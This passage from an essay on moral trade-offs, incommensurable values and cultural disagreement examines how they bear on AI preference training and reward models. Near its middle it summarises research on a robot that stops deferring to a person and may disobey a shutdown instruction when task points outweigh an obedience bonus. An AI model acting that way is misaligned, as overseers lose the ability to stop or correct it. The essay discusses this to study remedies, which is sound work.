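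The researchers checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A person violates GARP if their choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, both that one option is at least as good as another and that the other is better. In one of the scenarios, sparing a million civilians means that two million soldiers die. In another, it means that four million die. Someone who refuses to spare the civilians in the first scenario but spares them in the second has violated GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced those choices.

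Most people never violated GARP (71% in the original version, 77% when the civilians supported the war and 78% when the soldiers were volunteers). People answering at random would typically make 61 violations out of a possible 152. However, those who passed include 367 people who gave the same extreme answer every time, so they could not have contradicted themselves even if they refused to weigh anything. The 71% of participants who compromised at least once provide better evidence. Between 58% and 64% of them made no violations, depending on the version.

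The average answers also fitted a utility function, though not a weighted sum, which would have produced only extreme answers here. The estimated weight on civilian lives was 0.61 in the original version, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. So people can be consistent within a setting and still change their weights between settings, much as they would need to in the hospital example.

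Greene responded that his theory allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that it still can't explain why the compromises were consistent. They seem right about the version with absolute demands, but their claim that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises is too strong. Someone who always chose the halfway point would be consistent, apart from rounding, because this is the same as maximising the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. That rule may explain some individuals' choices, but it can't explain the overall results, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

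The study is strong evidence that many people can balance moral claims. However, both sides of this dilemma are lives, which people can count in the same unit. Honesty and family harmony share no such unit, so people might be less consistent about them. Consistency also would not show that a common scale exists in any deeper sense, or that the weights people use are right.

### Do language models have consistent moral rankings?

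Researchers have given similar tests to language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency in ordinary budgeting tasks, higher than people in comparable experiments. Moral questions are harder, as Seror (2024) found in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. He asked 39 models five moral questions in 161 rounds, varying the set of permitted answers. One question was whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random responders, though that is more than the two or so expected by chance.

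*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer models which of two moral violations was worse. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, but in only eight of those was the model at least 90% likely to follow the ranking on every pair. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet after each model's answers were averaged, four of the five appeared to have a neat ranking, with one kind of care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. The models answered without reasoning first, so they might do better with time to think. But for any model, and for people too, a utility function fitted to pooled choices can look orderly even if it describes none of the separate sets of choices.

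### Sen's objection

Even a consistent ranking may leave out what matters. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that economists expect too much of a single ranking when they use it to describe a person's choices, interests and welfare. He distinguished *sympathy*, in which other people's suffering makes a person worse off, from *commitment*, in which a person acts on a principle even if it makes them worse off. The daughter might tell her father the truth because it would hurt her to see him deceived, or because she thinks she owes it to him even though she would be happier saying nothing. She makes the same choice in both cases, but it reflects her own welfare only in the first.

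Sen suggested that people also rank their rankings. The daughter might have one ranking based on her own comfort and another based on duty, and wish she acted on the second more often. In "Plural Utility" (1981), he argued that utility could be a list of separate quantities instead of a single total. One option is then clearly better than another if it is better on every item. By that standard A, B and C remain unranked, because in any pair of them, each option is better on one value and worse on the other.

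The best reply is that a utility function can summarise choices without explaining them. An economist can accept the difference between sympathy and commitment and still give "tell him" the higher number in both cases. This defends the mathematics well, but an economist who relies on it can no longer claim that a higher number means a better life for the daughter.

A summary may also fail to predict her choices when circumstances change. Suppose her father says he doesn't want to know. If she meant to tell him out of respect for his wishes, she will now stay silent. If she can't bear keeping secrets, she may tell him anyway. A developer who wants to predict what she'll do next therefore has to know her reasons as well as her earlier choices.

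### Beyond preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply several of these objections to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue against the view, which they call preferentist, that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that being rational means maximising expected utility, and that aligning AI means satisfying the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

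They argue that preferences are a poor starting point because people construct them from reasons and values. The daughter's brother thinks that telling their father the news would be cruel. Because "cruel" describes an act as well as condemning it, the daughter can argue with her brother about whether the news really would torment their father, which she couldn't do if he had only given the act a score.

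Choices are also ambiguous evidence of what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone is pursuing their preferences or systematically acting against them, without further assumptions about the mistakes people make. Uncertainty adds to the problem. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that were inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

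Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards instead of matching preferences. These standards should suit the systems' social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and the people affected should have agreed on them. The researchers would keep reward models for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

A defender of reward models can again reply that the scores are only a summary. A developer could ask raters which answer a good assistant would give, instead of which they like better, and train a reward model on their judgments. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this, and the model could learn from the text what raters consider cruel. So a developer could accept the part of the criticism that concerns which question to ask raters and still use scores.

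The reply is weaker when two answers both meet the standard and neither is better. An assistant might reasonably recommend either A or B, but a reward model will usually score one higher, and training will push the assistant towards it. The summary also doesn't justify a recommendation. If B scores higher than A, the developer knows something about how raters chose, but still has to give the daughter a reason to ask her father first.

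## Handling values that people refuse to trade

The daughter in the diagnosis case might refuse to assign honesty a weight. She could say that she would never mislead her father, whatever the family gained, which ranks honesty strictly ahead of the other values. Or she could say that she can't rank telling him plainly against first asking how much he wants to know. A single score hides both refusals, and a strict ranking needs different mathematics from a missing one.

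### One value strictly first

*Lexicographic* preferences rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If the daughter puts honesty first and family harmony second, she will pick the more honest option even if it is only slightly more honest and much worse for harmony. With the scores from the utility example, she would rank A (tell him plainly, 0.9 for honesty) first, C (partial disclosure, 0.65) second and B (ask him first, 0.5) third.

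A utility function can represent her ranking of three options. It can't do so if honesty and harmony may each take any value from 0 to 1, as Debreu showed in 1954. The proof is short:

1. At any level of honesty, full harmony beats no harmony, so it must get a higher number. That leaves a gap between the two numbers, and every such gap contains a fraction.
2. Any higher level of honesty beats the first level even with no harmony, so its gap lies entirely above the first gap.
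3. Every level of honesty therefore needs a fraction of its own. But there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the fractions run out.

If honesty and harmony are scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, giving honesty more than 100 times the weight of harmony ranks the options in any single choice the same way as always putting honesty first. This can fail when a system adds up results over many choices, because enough harmony gained elsewhere will eventually outweigh one lie.

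Strict priority also gives odd results under uncertainty. If honesty always comes first, a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the father outweighs any amount of comfort, so comfort almost never counts. A coarser rule is often more sensible. If the daughter insists only on telling no outright lies, all three options are acceptable, so she can choose between them on harmony and should ask her father first (option B). A developer who writes "honesty comes first" into a model's principles has to specify which rule they mean, because strict priority ranks B last and the coarser rule ranks it first.

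### No ranking between two options

The daughter's other refusal violates completeness. Economists can represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions, $u_1, \dots, u_n$, that must all agree:

$$x \succ y \quad \text{only if} \quad u_k(x) > u_k(y) \text{ for every } k$$

If some functions favour $x$ and others favour $y$, the two options are incomparable for her. Suppose she thinks that any weight on honesty from 0.55 to 0.65 is reasonable:

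| Option | Total at 0.55 | Total at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| A: tell plainly | 0.585 | 0.655 |
| B: ask first | 0.635 | 0.605 |
| C: partial disclosure | 0.560 | 0.580 |

Both A and B beat C under every set of weights in the range, but whether A beats B depends on the weights. She can therefore rule out C while refusing to rank A and B.

Incomparability is easy to confuse with a tie, because a person has no preference in either case. The *small-improvement test* distinguishes them by making one option slightly better and asking the person again. If the options were equal, any real improvement should break the tie. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He could learn that he would be slightly more useful in the war and still have no preference.

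For the daughter, the improvement might be a nurse who can stay with the family afterwards, which raises A's score for harmony from 0.2 to 0.25. If her weight on honesty were exactly 0.6, where A and B tie, the nurse would lift A from 0.62 to 0.64, and A would win. But with her range of weights, the improved A still loses at 0.55 (0.608 to 0.635) and wins at 0.65, so she remains torn. Being unable to rank two options is different from holding one value sacred, because a larger improvement would settle her choice. If A's harmony score rose to 0.35, A would win at every weight in the range.

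The test can give a false positive. Suppose the daughter has one utility function but notices only differences larger than 1. If A is worth 0, B 0.5 and the improved A 1.2, she will prefer the improved A to A but have no preference between B and either version of A. Her preferences meet the test for incomparability, but only because she can't detect small differences.

### Thinking harder, or avoiding the choice

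In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's value pluralism model, when two of a person's values clash, they can play down one if they care much more about the other. If they care about both strongly and roughly equally, they have to find a way to combine them, which takes more complex reasoning. Tetlock (1984) rated confidential interviews with 89 members of the British House of Commons on how far the members recognized several sides of an issue and connected them. Moderate socialists showed the most complex reasoning, followed by moderate conservatives, and then by extreme conservatives and extreme socialists. This fits the model if moderate socialists care most evenly about freedom and equality. But the finding is a correlation, and people who already think in complex ways may be drawn to moderate politics.

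People can also avoid the choice. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) describes an experiment in which participants played drug regulators. A drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, and its side effects would kill none, 100 or 300. When the drug would kill some people but save more, and participants expected to answer publicly for their decision, many wanted to delay the decision for a year, the longest time allowed, even though the researchers had told them that a safer drug was very unlikely to appear by then. Many also referred the decision to another agency when given the chance.

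An AI assistant could learn the same habits. "Only you can decide" is often the right thing to tell the daughter, but an assistant trained to avoid complaints would say it too. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the answer helps her decide, for example by suggesting how she might find out what her father wants to know.

### Taboo trade-offs

People find some choices offensive even to consider. Fiske and Tetlock define a taboo trade-off as a comparison or exchange that violates people's strong sense of what a relationship is. Using Fiske's four relational models, they argue that the worst offence is to apply market pricing to communal sharing, as when a son asks his mother for the bill after her Thanksgiving dinner. Whether an exchange is acceptable also depends on its direction. A person may buy a birthday present for a friend but may not sell one that a friend has given her.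 Similarly, the Tiv admired trading food for brass rods but looked down on trading rods for food.

Fiske and Tetlock argue that comparing values that people refuse to trade damages those values, which is a stronger claim than that the comparison is hard. They sum this up as "to compare is to destroy". On their account, a parent who names a price for a child has shown that he isn't a proper parent.

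*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) tested the idea. In the first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged five routine purchases, such as food or a house, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body parts and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians were hardly bothered by any of the purchases, but the analysis included only 12 libertarians.

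The researchers also looked for *moral cleansing*, in which people reaffirm their values after merely thinking about a violation. They asked the students whether they would volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals' willingness averaged 5.68 if they had already read the list of taboo purchases and 4.35 if they hadn't, while conservatives' averaged 5.46 and 4.48. Reading the list didn't change libertarians' or socialists' willingness. The students reported only what they intended to do, and the list may also have made them think that such proposals were a real threat.

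In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on saving Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or on other hospital needs. In the other version, he had one liver for two equally sick boys. The researchers call this kind of conflict between two sacred values a *tragic* trade-off. Participants read that Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought.

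When he saved Johnny instead of the money, outrage averaged 1.51 if he had decided quickly and 3.43 if he had agonised first. So people thought less of him for weighing the money, even though they approved of his choice. When he had to choose between two boys, the effect reversed, and outrage averaged 4.37 after a quick decision and 3.18 after a slow one. The stories always described quick decisions as easy and slow ones as difficult, so the experiment can't show whether participants were reacting to the time he took or to how hard he found the decision.

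This matters for assistants that show their reasoning. The daughter's choice between honesty and her father's peace of mind is tragic, and she will probably want to see an assistant take it seriously. But if an uncle offered to pay off her mortgage in exchange for her silence, an assistant that listed the mortgage among the advantages of saying nothing might disgust her, even if it went on to recommend telling the truth.

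### How firm are the refusals?

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call values "protected" when people say they will not trade them, especially for money. They argue that such values come from rules about what one may do, so people who hold them often ignore quantity. Someone who believes that destroying a natural forest is forbidden may think that destroying a large one is no worse than destroying a small one. Baron and Spranca also expected people to get angry at the idea of a trade-off and to deny, out of wishful thinking, that one is necessary.

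In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) asked whether people who say a value should never give way mean it. Many participants dropped that claim after thinking about possible counterexamples. People were also more willing to accept a violation if the harm was small or unlikely. These people seem to have stated a strong rule without checking it against hard cases. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, similarly reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone has described it as routine or tragic.

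*Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested responses to hypothetical peace deals among 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Participants saw one of three randomly assigned versions: the compromise alone, the compromise with an added material benefit, or the compromise with a symbolic one by the adversary over one of its own sacred values. Among those who considered the issue sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, while the adversary's symbolic compromise reduced it.

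A weighted sum predicts the opposite of the first result, because adding a benefit to an option can never lower its total. Lexicographic preferences don't explain the result either. If land always comes first, money should make no difference, but the offer of money made things worse. The offer seems to have carried a meaning, perhaps that the other side thought these people could be bought. A reward model scores the whole deal, so it could learn this pattern, but only if its training data include judgments from people for whom the issue is sacred.

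The two sets of findings can both be right. Baron and Leshner gave people reasons to reconsider a rule, while Ginges and colleagues made their participants an offer. The participants also differed. *Reframing Sacred Values* points out that studies such as Baron and Spranca's and Tetlock's commonly relied on American college student volunteers, whereas the research on Israelis and Palestinians sampled people living with the conflict.

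So a developer shouldn't treat every stated refusal as an infinite weight, or assume that anyone would make the trade for enough compensation. If the daughter says she could never keep anything from her father, an assistant might ask whether she would still tell him if he had said he didn't want to know. Baron and Leshner used counterexamples of this kind. The question respects her value, whereas offering her compensation would not.

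### Choosing without a common scale

Ecological economists face these refusals when, for example, a cost-benefit analysis of a dam puts a price on the river and some of the people who live beside it reject any price. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Joan Martinez-Alier, Giuseppe Munda and John O'Neill, 1998) separates several assumptions that such an analysis treats as one. *Strong commensurability* means that one scale measures how much better each option is. *Weak commensurability* means that one scale puts the options in order. Both belong to *strong comparability*, the view that a single term, such as "more valuable", can rank everything. The paper defends *weak comparability*, the view that conflicts between values may be impossible to remove but people can still choose rationally by using practical judgment.

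Multi-criteria evaluation puts this into practice by keeping a separate score for each criterion. One family of methods, outranking, compares the options in pairs. Option X outranks option Y if criteria with enough combined importance favour X and no criterion counts too heavily against it. Suppose honesty has an importance of 0.6 and harmony 0.4, X needs at least 0.6 in its favour, and a deficit of more than 0.5 on either criterion is a veto. Then:

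- A outranks C, since A is more honest and its deficit on harmony is only 0.25;
- C outranks B for the same reason, with a deficit of 0.35;
- A doesn't outrank B, because its deficit on harmony is 0.6, and B doesn't outrank A, because only harmony favours it.

A and B are therefore incomparable. The importance figures work like votes here, so nobody has to state how much harmony a unit of honesty is worth. But the results don't form a ranking, because A outranks C and C outranks B, yet A doesn't outrank B. Analysts usually take a shortlist from them. One standard rule keeps A and B, because only C outranks B, and A eliminates C. The method also moves some of the difficulty to choosing the thresholds. With a veto at 0.7 instead of 0.5, A would have outranked every other option.

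Governments have endorsed a similar approach to valuing nature. In 2022 the member states of IPBES, an intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, approved the summary of an assessment of nature's values. The assessment distinguishes instrumental values (a river supplies water), intrinsic values (the river's life matters in itself) and relational values (fishing there is part of who a family is). It found more than 50 valuation methods, but 74% of the valuation studies it reviewed focused on instrumental values, 20% on intrinsic values and 6% on relational ones. It advises people to choose methods according to their relevance to the decision and the values involved, their robustness, and the resources they need.

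The assessment is a useful precedent for AI developers because it shows that a large official body can recognise several kinds of value and still give usable advice about method. Developers could ask the same three questions about pairwise comparisons, which need few resources and are fairly robust but are not very relevant to values that people refuse to compare. The assessment doesn't settle what to do when two well-chosen methods favour different options, and an assistant can't wait for an answer to that before replying to the daughter.

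### What forced choices do to the data

In preference training, a rater has to choose between two answers even if she finds them incomparable, and the data don't record that she couldn't compare them. An "incomparable" button might help, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish "incomparable" from "equal" or "not sure".

This seems too pessimistic, because developers could run the small-improvement test without explaining it to anyone. Suppose the daughter uses a new weight each time someone forces her to choose, drawn evenly from her range of 0.55 to 0.65. She will pick A over B half the time. Adding the nurse to A raises that to about 71%. If she had instead valued A and B exactly equally, and answered with little noise, she would have picked the improved A nearly every time. However, raters would have to answer several versions of the same question.

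Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forced choices can make an AI system less willing to accept supervision. They model a robot that learns a person's preferences from choices and then has three options. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may stop it. The argument runs as follows:

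1. If the person is rational, the robot never loses by deferring.
2. If the person makes random errors, deferring is worse for a robot that is certain of its estimate of her preferences, since her errors can only spoil its plan.
3. A rational person with two utility functions, whom someone forces to choose between incomparable options, may use different weights on different occasions. Her choices will sometimes reverse, so she looks like someone who makes errors.
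4. A robot that is certain of its estimate will therefore stop deferring to her, although she has made no mistake.

The remedy is to let people report that options are incomparable and to have the robot learn several utility functions. The third step is an insight about preference data, but the conclusion depends on how certain the robot is. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, whether it should defer to someone who makes errors depends on the case. Better estimates of uncertainty would therefore remove part of the problem even if people still had to choose between the options.

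The last part of the title concerns strict priority. Preferences are *Archimedean* if enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one. Suppose a robot earns up to 10 points for each task and a bonus of 25 for obeying an instruction to shut down. It will obey if disobeying would let it finish only two tasks, but it may disobey to finish three, which can earn 30 points. A bigger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it, while an infinite one makes all obedient plans equally good, so the robot can't choose among them. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic pair, in which the robot compares plans by obedience first and uses tasks only to break ties.

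Strict priority works well for shutdown, because the instruction is clear and the robot can usually tell whether it has obeyed. But it isn't always necessary. If the total gain from disobeying has a known limit, a large enough finite bonus for obeying has the same effect. The researchers also admit that strict priority works badly for vaguer rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" strictly first might never fetch anything by car. They leave open how to build such priorities into a real system.

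Language models already seem to apply strict priorities without being asked to. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine an answer, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even against a bundle of 20 others, and rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. An assistant with the same tendency, told that honesty matters most to the daughter, might infer that honesty outweighs everything else she cares about.

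A model's inconsistent answers need not be noise either. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of several consistent rankings can explain a model's circular choices. Such a model resembles the daughter whose weights change.

### Does incommensurability defeat every fixed specification?

*The Specification Trap* gives several arguments against fixed specifications. One, based on pluralism, is that no consistent utility function can completely represent incommensurable values. This follows if incommensurability leaves some options unranked. But a fixed specification can also be a set of utility functions that ranks one option above another only when all the functions agree, and such a set can leave two options unranked.

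*The Specification Trap* partly concedes this. It accepts that a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every value, can represent plural values. But a system still has to choose one option when it acts. The system can use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which doesn't scale.

Wang points out that the frontier contains every option that is best on some value, so preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on it. The frontier therefore doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from ties. Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights, and giving the system a preference only if they all rank the options the same way. This rule would leave out the cake and keep A and B, and it passes the small-improvement test. Nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. If the reward models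 learned their weights from data, their rankings might also differ because there was too little data, and the system would then treat an easy choice as a hard one.

With such a rule, the three ways of acting look less damaging. If A and B are both acceptable, an assistant that picks one at random has not claimed that option is better, and has stayed within its specification. Random picking seems wrong for something as serious as a father's last months, but there the assistant can ask the daughter, who has to make the decision anyway. It needs to defer only on the choices that the rule flags. The objection is stronger against a self-driving car, which can't stop to consult anyone.

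An assistant that picks arbitrarily between incomparable plans also needs a rule against recommending a plan that is worse than one the user has already given up. Developers can write this rule down in advance. Suppose the daughter has arranged for the nurse to be there when she tells her father. The assistant suggests asking him first instead, which is permissible because the two plans are incomparable. Later it suggests telling him plainly without the nurse, which is incomparable with asking first. Without the rule, each step is allowed, yet she ends up with a worse version of her original plan.

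Part of the objection remains, because somebody has to choose the range of acceptable weights. The daughter's range ran from 0.55 to 0.65. If it had started at 0.61, A would have beaten B outright and her choice would not have counted as hard. Pluralists who deny that any exact weight is correct will also deny that the exact ends of a range are correct. A developer can answer that a rough range misrepresents people less than a single number does, but must still justify the range and their authority to set it.

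## Choosing whose values count, and who decides

Anyone who sets a range of acceptable weights has to take them from some group of people, but Smart and colleagues found that alignment papers seldom specify which group. How much the choice of group matters depends partly on how much people differ.

### How far nations agree

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) found that people in 13 nations rank Schwartz's ten values in much the same order. Benevolence came first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power came last. The correlation between each nation's average ratings of the ten values and the averages for the other nations ranged from 0.80 for Chile to 0.97 for white South Africans, with a mean of 0.92. Schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54 produced nearly the same order.

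High correlations can hide real differences. The teachers' average ratings correlated 0.93 with the students', yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Black African samples rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. The African teacher samples correlated 0.92 with each other but only 0.80 with the worldwide pattern, so they seem to share a distinct ranking of values, though some of the African data were unreliable. Each comparison included only five or six African nations, so the worldwide average mostly reflects other nations.

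Similar national averages don't make individuals similar either. Researchers can calculate what share of the variation lies between countries:

$$\text{share between countries} = \frac{\text{variance of the country averages}}{\text{variance among all individuals}}$$

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how much people's value priorities vary within and between countries, using three sets of data, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. Most of the variation lay within countries. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the results refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity looked like a value whose importance people might learn from their national culture.

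The World Values Survey, conducted around the world since 1981, is better known for the differences it has found between countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised its results on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, based on answers to questions about God, national pride, obedience and abortion. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, based on answers to questions about trust, political protest, homosexuality and economic security. Sweden scores high on both, while the United States scores high on self-expression but is more traditional than most rich countries.

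These findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Schwartz and Bardi's respondents rated general goals, whereas Inglehart and Welzel chose questions on which countries differ. People in two countries can both put benevolence first and still disagree about abortion. The two dimensions describe national averages, so a developer could use them to check that a sample of countries is diverse, but not to guess what one Swedish user thinks.

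### Where Western samples mislead

General ratings may also hide differences in what people do. Around 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies, including groups of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Students in industrial countries usually offer 40% to 50% and often reject very low offers.

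In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the offer is rejected. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average and almost never rejected an offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half on average. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person in debt to the giver. Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and worked more with people outside their families. Individuals' age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation in offers. So if a developer asks raters which answer is "fairer", the result may depend on how their society makes a living.

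In 2010 Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan reviewed comparisons on topics from visual perception to moral reasoning, and argued that people in WEIRD societies are often unusual. They cited a count in which 96% of the participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. Such samples are more misleading for some questions than for others. In Schwartz and Bardi's study, students ranked the ten values in almost the same order as the representative samples did, but a researcher who played the ultimatum game only with students would not have learned how differently the Au and Gnau play it.

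### Who thinks a dying patient should know

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, put almost exactly the daughter's question to 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer and asked what the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide about life support.

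| Group | Tell the patient it is cancer | Tell the patient they will probably die | Patient should decide on life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. Many Korean and Mexican American respondents thought that only the family should know.

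The researchers gave some of the reasons to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Korean American parents expected their children to care for them and understand what they would want, an idea known as *hyodo*, or filial piety. Mexican American respondents often said that a blunt prognosis would make patients "die faster". The first reason is about what children owe their parents, while the second is partly a claim about health that doctors could test.

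The groups clearly differ, but ethnicity predicts any one person's view poorly. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the formula above shows that only about 7% of the variation in the second column is between the four groups, and 93% is within them. Even a share this small can matter a great deal, since here it is enough for most European Americans to give one answer and most Korean Americans the other.

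Some differences within groups were large. Among Mexican Americans, 62% of those who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" wanted the patient to hear the prognosis, compared with 44% of the rest. Among European Americans, the figure was 81% for Protestants and 52% for Jewish respondents. Opinions also change over time. Blackhall and colleagues cite surveys in which 90% of American doctors in 1961 did not tell patients they had cancer, while 97% in 1979 had a policy of telling them.

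Blackhall and colleagues therefore advise doctors to ask patients whether they want to receive the information themselves or leave it to their families. This is good advice for an assistant too, though it isn't neutral. Asking gives the patient the first say, and in a family that always shields the sick, the father may infer from the question that something is badly wrong.

### Telling disagreement from error

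When raters disagree, some may be careless or misinformed, or they may hold different values. *Cultural consensus theory* offers a way to find out which. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) developed it for anthropologists, who often have to question people without knowing the right answers or who knows them best. The theory's central idea is that people who know the answers will agree with each other, while people who guess will agree only by chance.

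For yes-or-no questions, suppose informant $i$ knows an answer with probability $D_i$, called their *cultural competence*, and otherwise guesses. Two informants give the same answer if both know it, and half the time if at least one of them is guessing. The proportion of questions on which they match is therefore

$$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_i D_j = 2M_{ij} - 1$$

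Each pair of informants gives one such equation, so three informants give enough equations to work out their three competences. Suppose an interviewer asks three of the daughter's aunts 40 questions about what their community expects when someone is dying. The first aunt matches each of the others on 28 questions, and the other two match each other on 25. The match rates are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.625, so the products $D_iD_j$ are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25. The first aunt's competence is therefore 0.8, and each of the others has a competence of 0.5.

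Allowing for lucky guesses, the first aunt is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 75% of the time. If she says yes to a question and they both say no, the majority answer is no. Under the model, the two answers are equally likely, because her odds of 9 to 1 for yes exactly balance their two sets of odds of 3 to 1 for no.

The calculation assumes that informants answer independently, that each informant's competence is the same for every question, and that one set of correct answers applies to them all. To test whether the data fit these assumptions, researchers put the products for all pairs into a table and use factor analysis to look for patterns. Each pattern has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If the informants share one set of answers, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and every informant should have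 a positive score on the first pattern.

An invented example with six raters, each with a competence of 0.8 by the standards of their own group, shows why both conditions matter. (Real data would also contain some noise.)

| Six raters | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Scores on the first pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group with shared answers | 3.84 | 0 | All positive |
| Two groups of three, opposed on half the questions | 1.92 | 1.92 | No single pattern dominates |
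| Two groups of three, opposed on every question | 3.84 | 0 | Three positive, three negative |

Romney and colleagues analyzed how 24 people in one Guatemalan town had classified 27 diseases. The informants shared a set of beliefs about which diseases are contagious, since the first pattern in their answers explained 69% of the variation and the second explained 8%. On which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people who answered had negative scores. They concluded that the informants had no shared beliefs about remedies.

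The method can recover answers well. The researchers gave 41 students a true-or-false quiz, and estimates of each student's competence based only on agreement among the students' answers correlated 0.93 with estimates based on their scores. But the method also marked one false statement as true, because most of the students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

Developers could use the theory to tell error from disagreement among their raters. If one pattern dominates and a few raters have low scores, those raters are probably careless or unfamiliar with the subject, and the developer can give their answers less weight. If two patterns are about equally strong, the raters probably belong to groups with different answers, and averaging them would misrepresent both. Many developers skip this test. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological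 Lens* (2025) lists six cultural benchmarks that treat the majority's answer as correct.

However, the test can miss a small minority. Suppose 90 raters share one set of answers, 10 share another that differs on a quarter of the questions, and everyone is equally careful. The first eigenvalue is about 13 times the second and all the scores are positive, so the data pass. But the ten get an estimated competence of about 0.43 instead of 0.8, so a developer who dropped the "worst" raters would remove the people with different values. It would make sense to check whether the low scorers agree with each other before dropping anyone.

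The theory also doesn't suit every question. Romney and colleagues designed it for shared beliefs and said that preferences need other models. A developer could apply it to "Would people in your community expect a daughter to tell her father?", but "Which answer do you like better?" may have no shared answer key. The theory also requires raters to answer many of the same questions, whereas in preference training, often only one or two people judge each comparison.

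Later versions relax some of these limits. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan, 2023) describes a model that looks for several incompatible consensuses in one population and uses neural networks to handle sparse data. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) replaces the eigenvalue test with a more direct measure of how well the inferred answers predict what people said.

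Language models are poor substitutes for a country's human raters. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied consensus theory to World Values Survey answers from ten countries and to answers from ten models prompted to respond for those countries. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other more than people did, but they matched the human consensus on fewer than half of the questions. Most of the models were at least a year old, so newer ones may do better.

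### What surveys cannot settle

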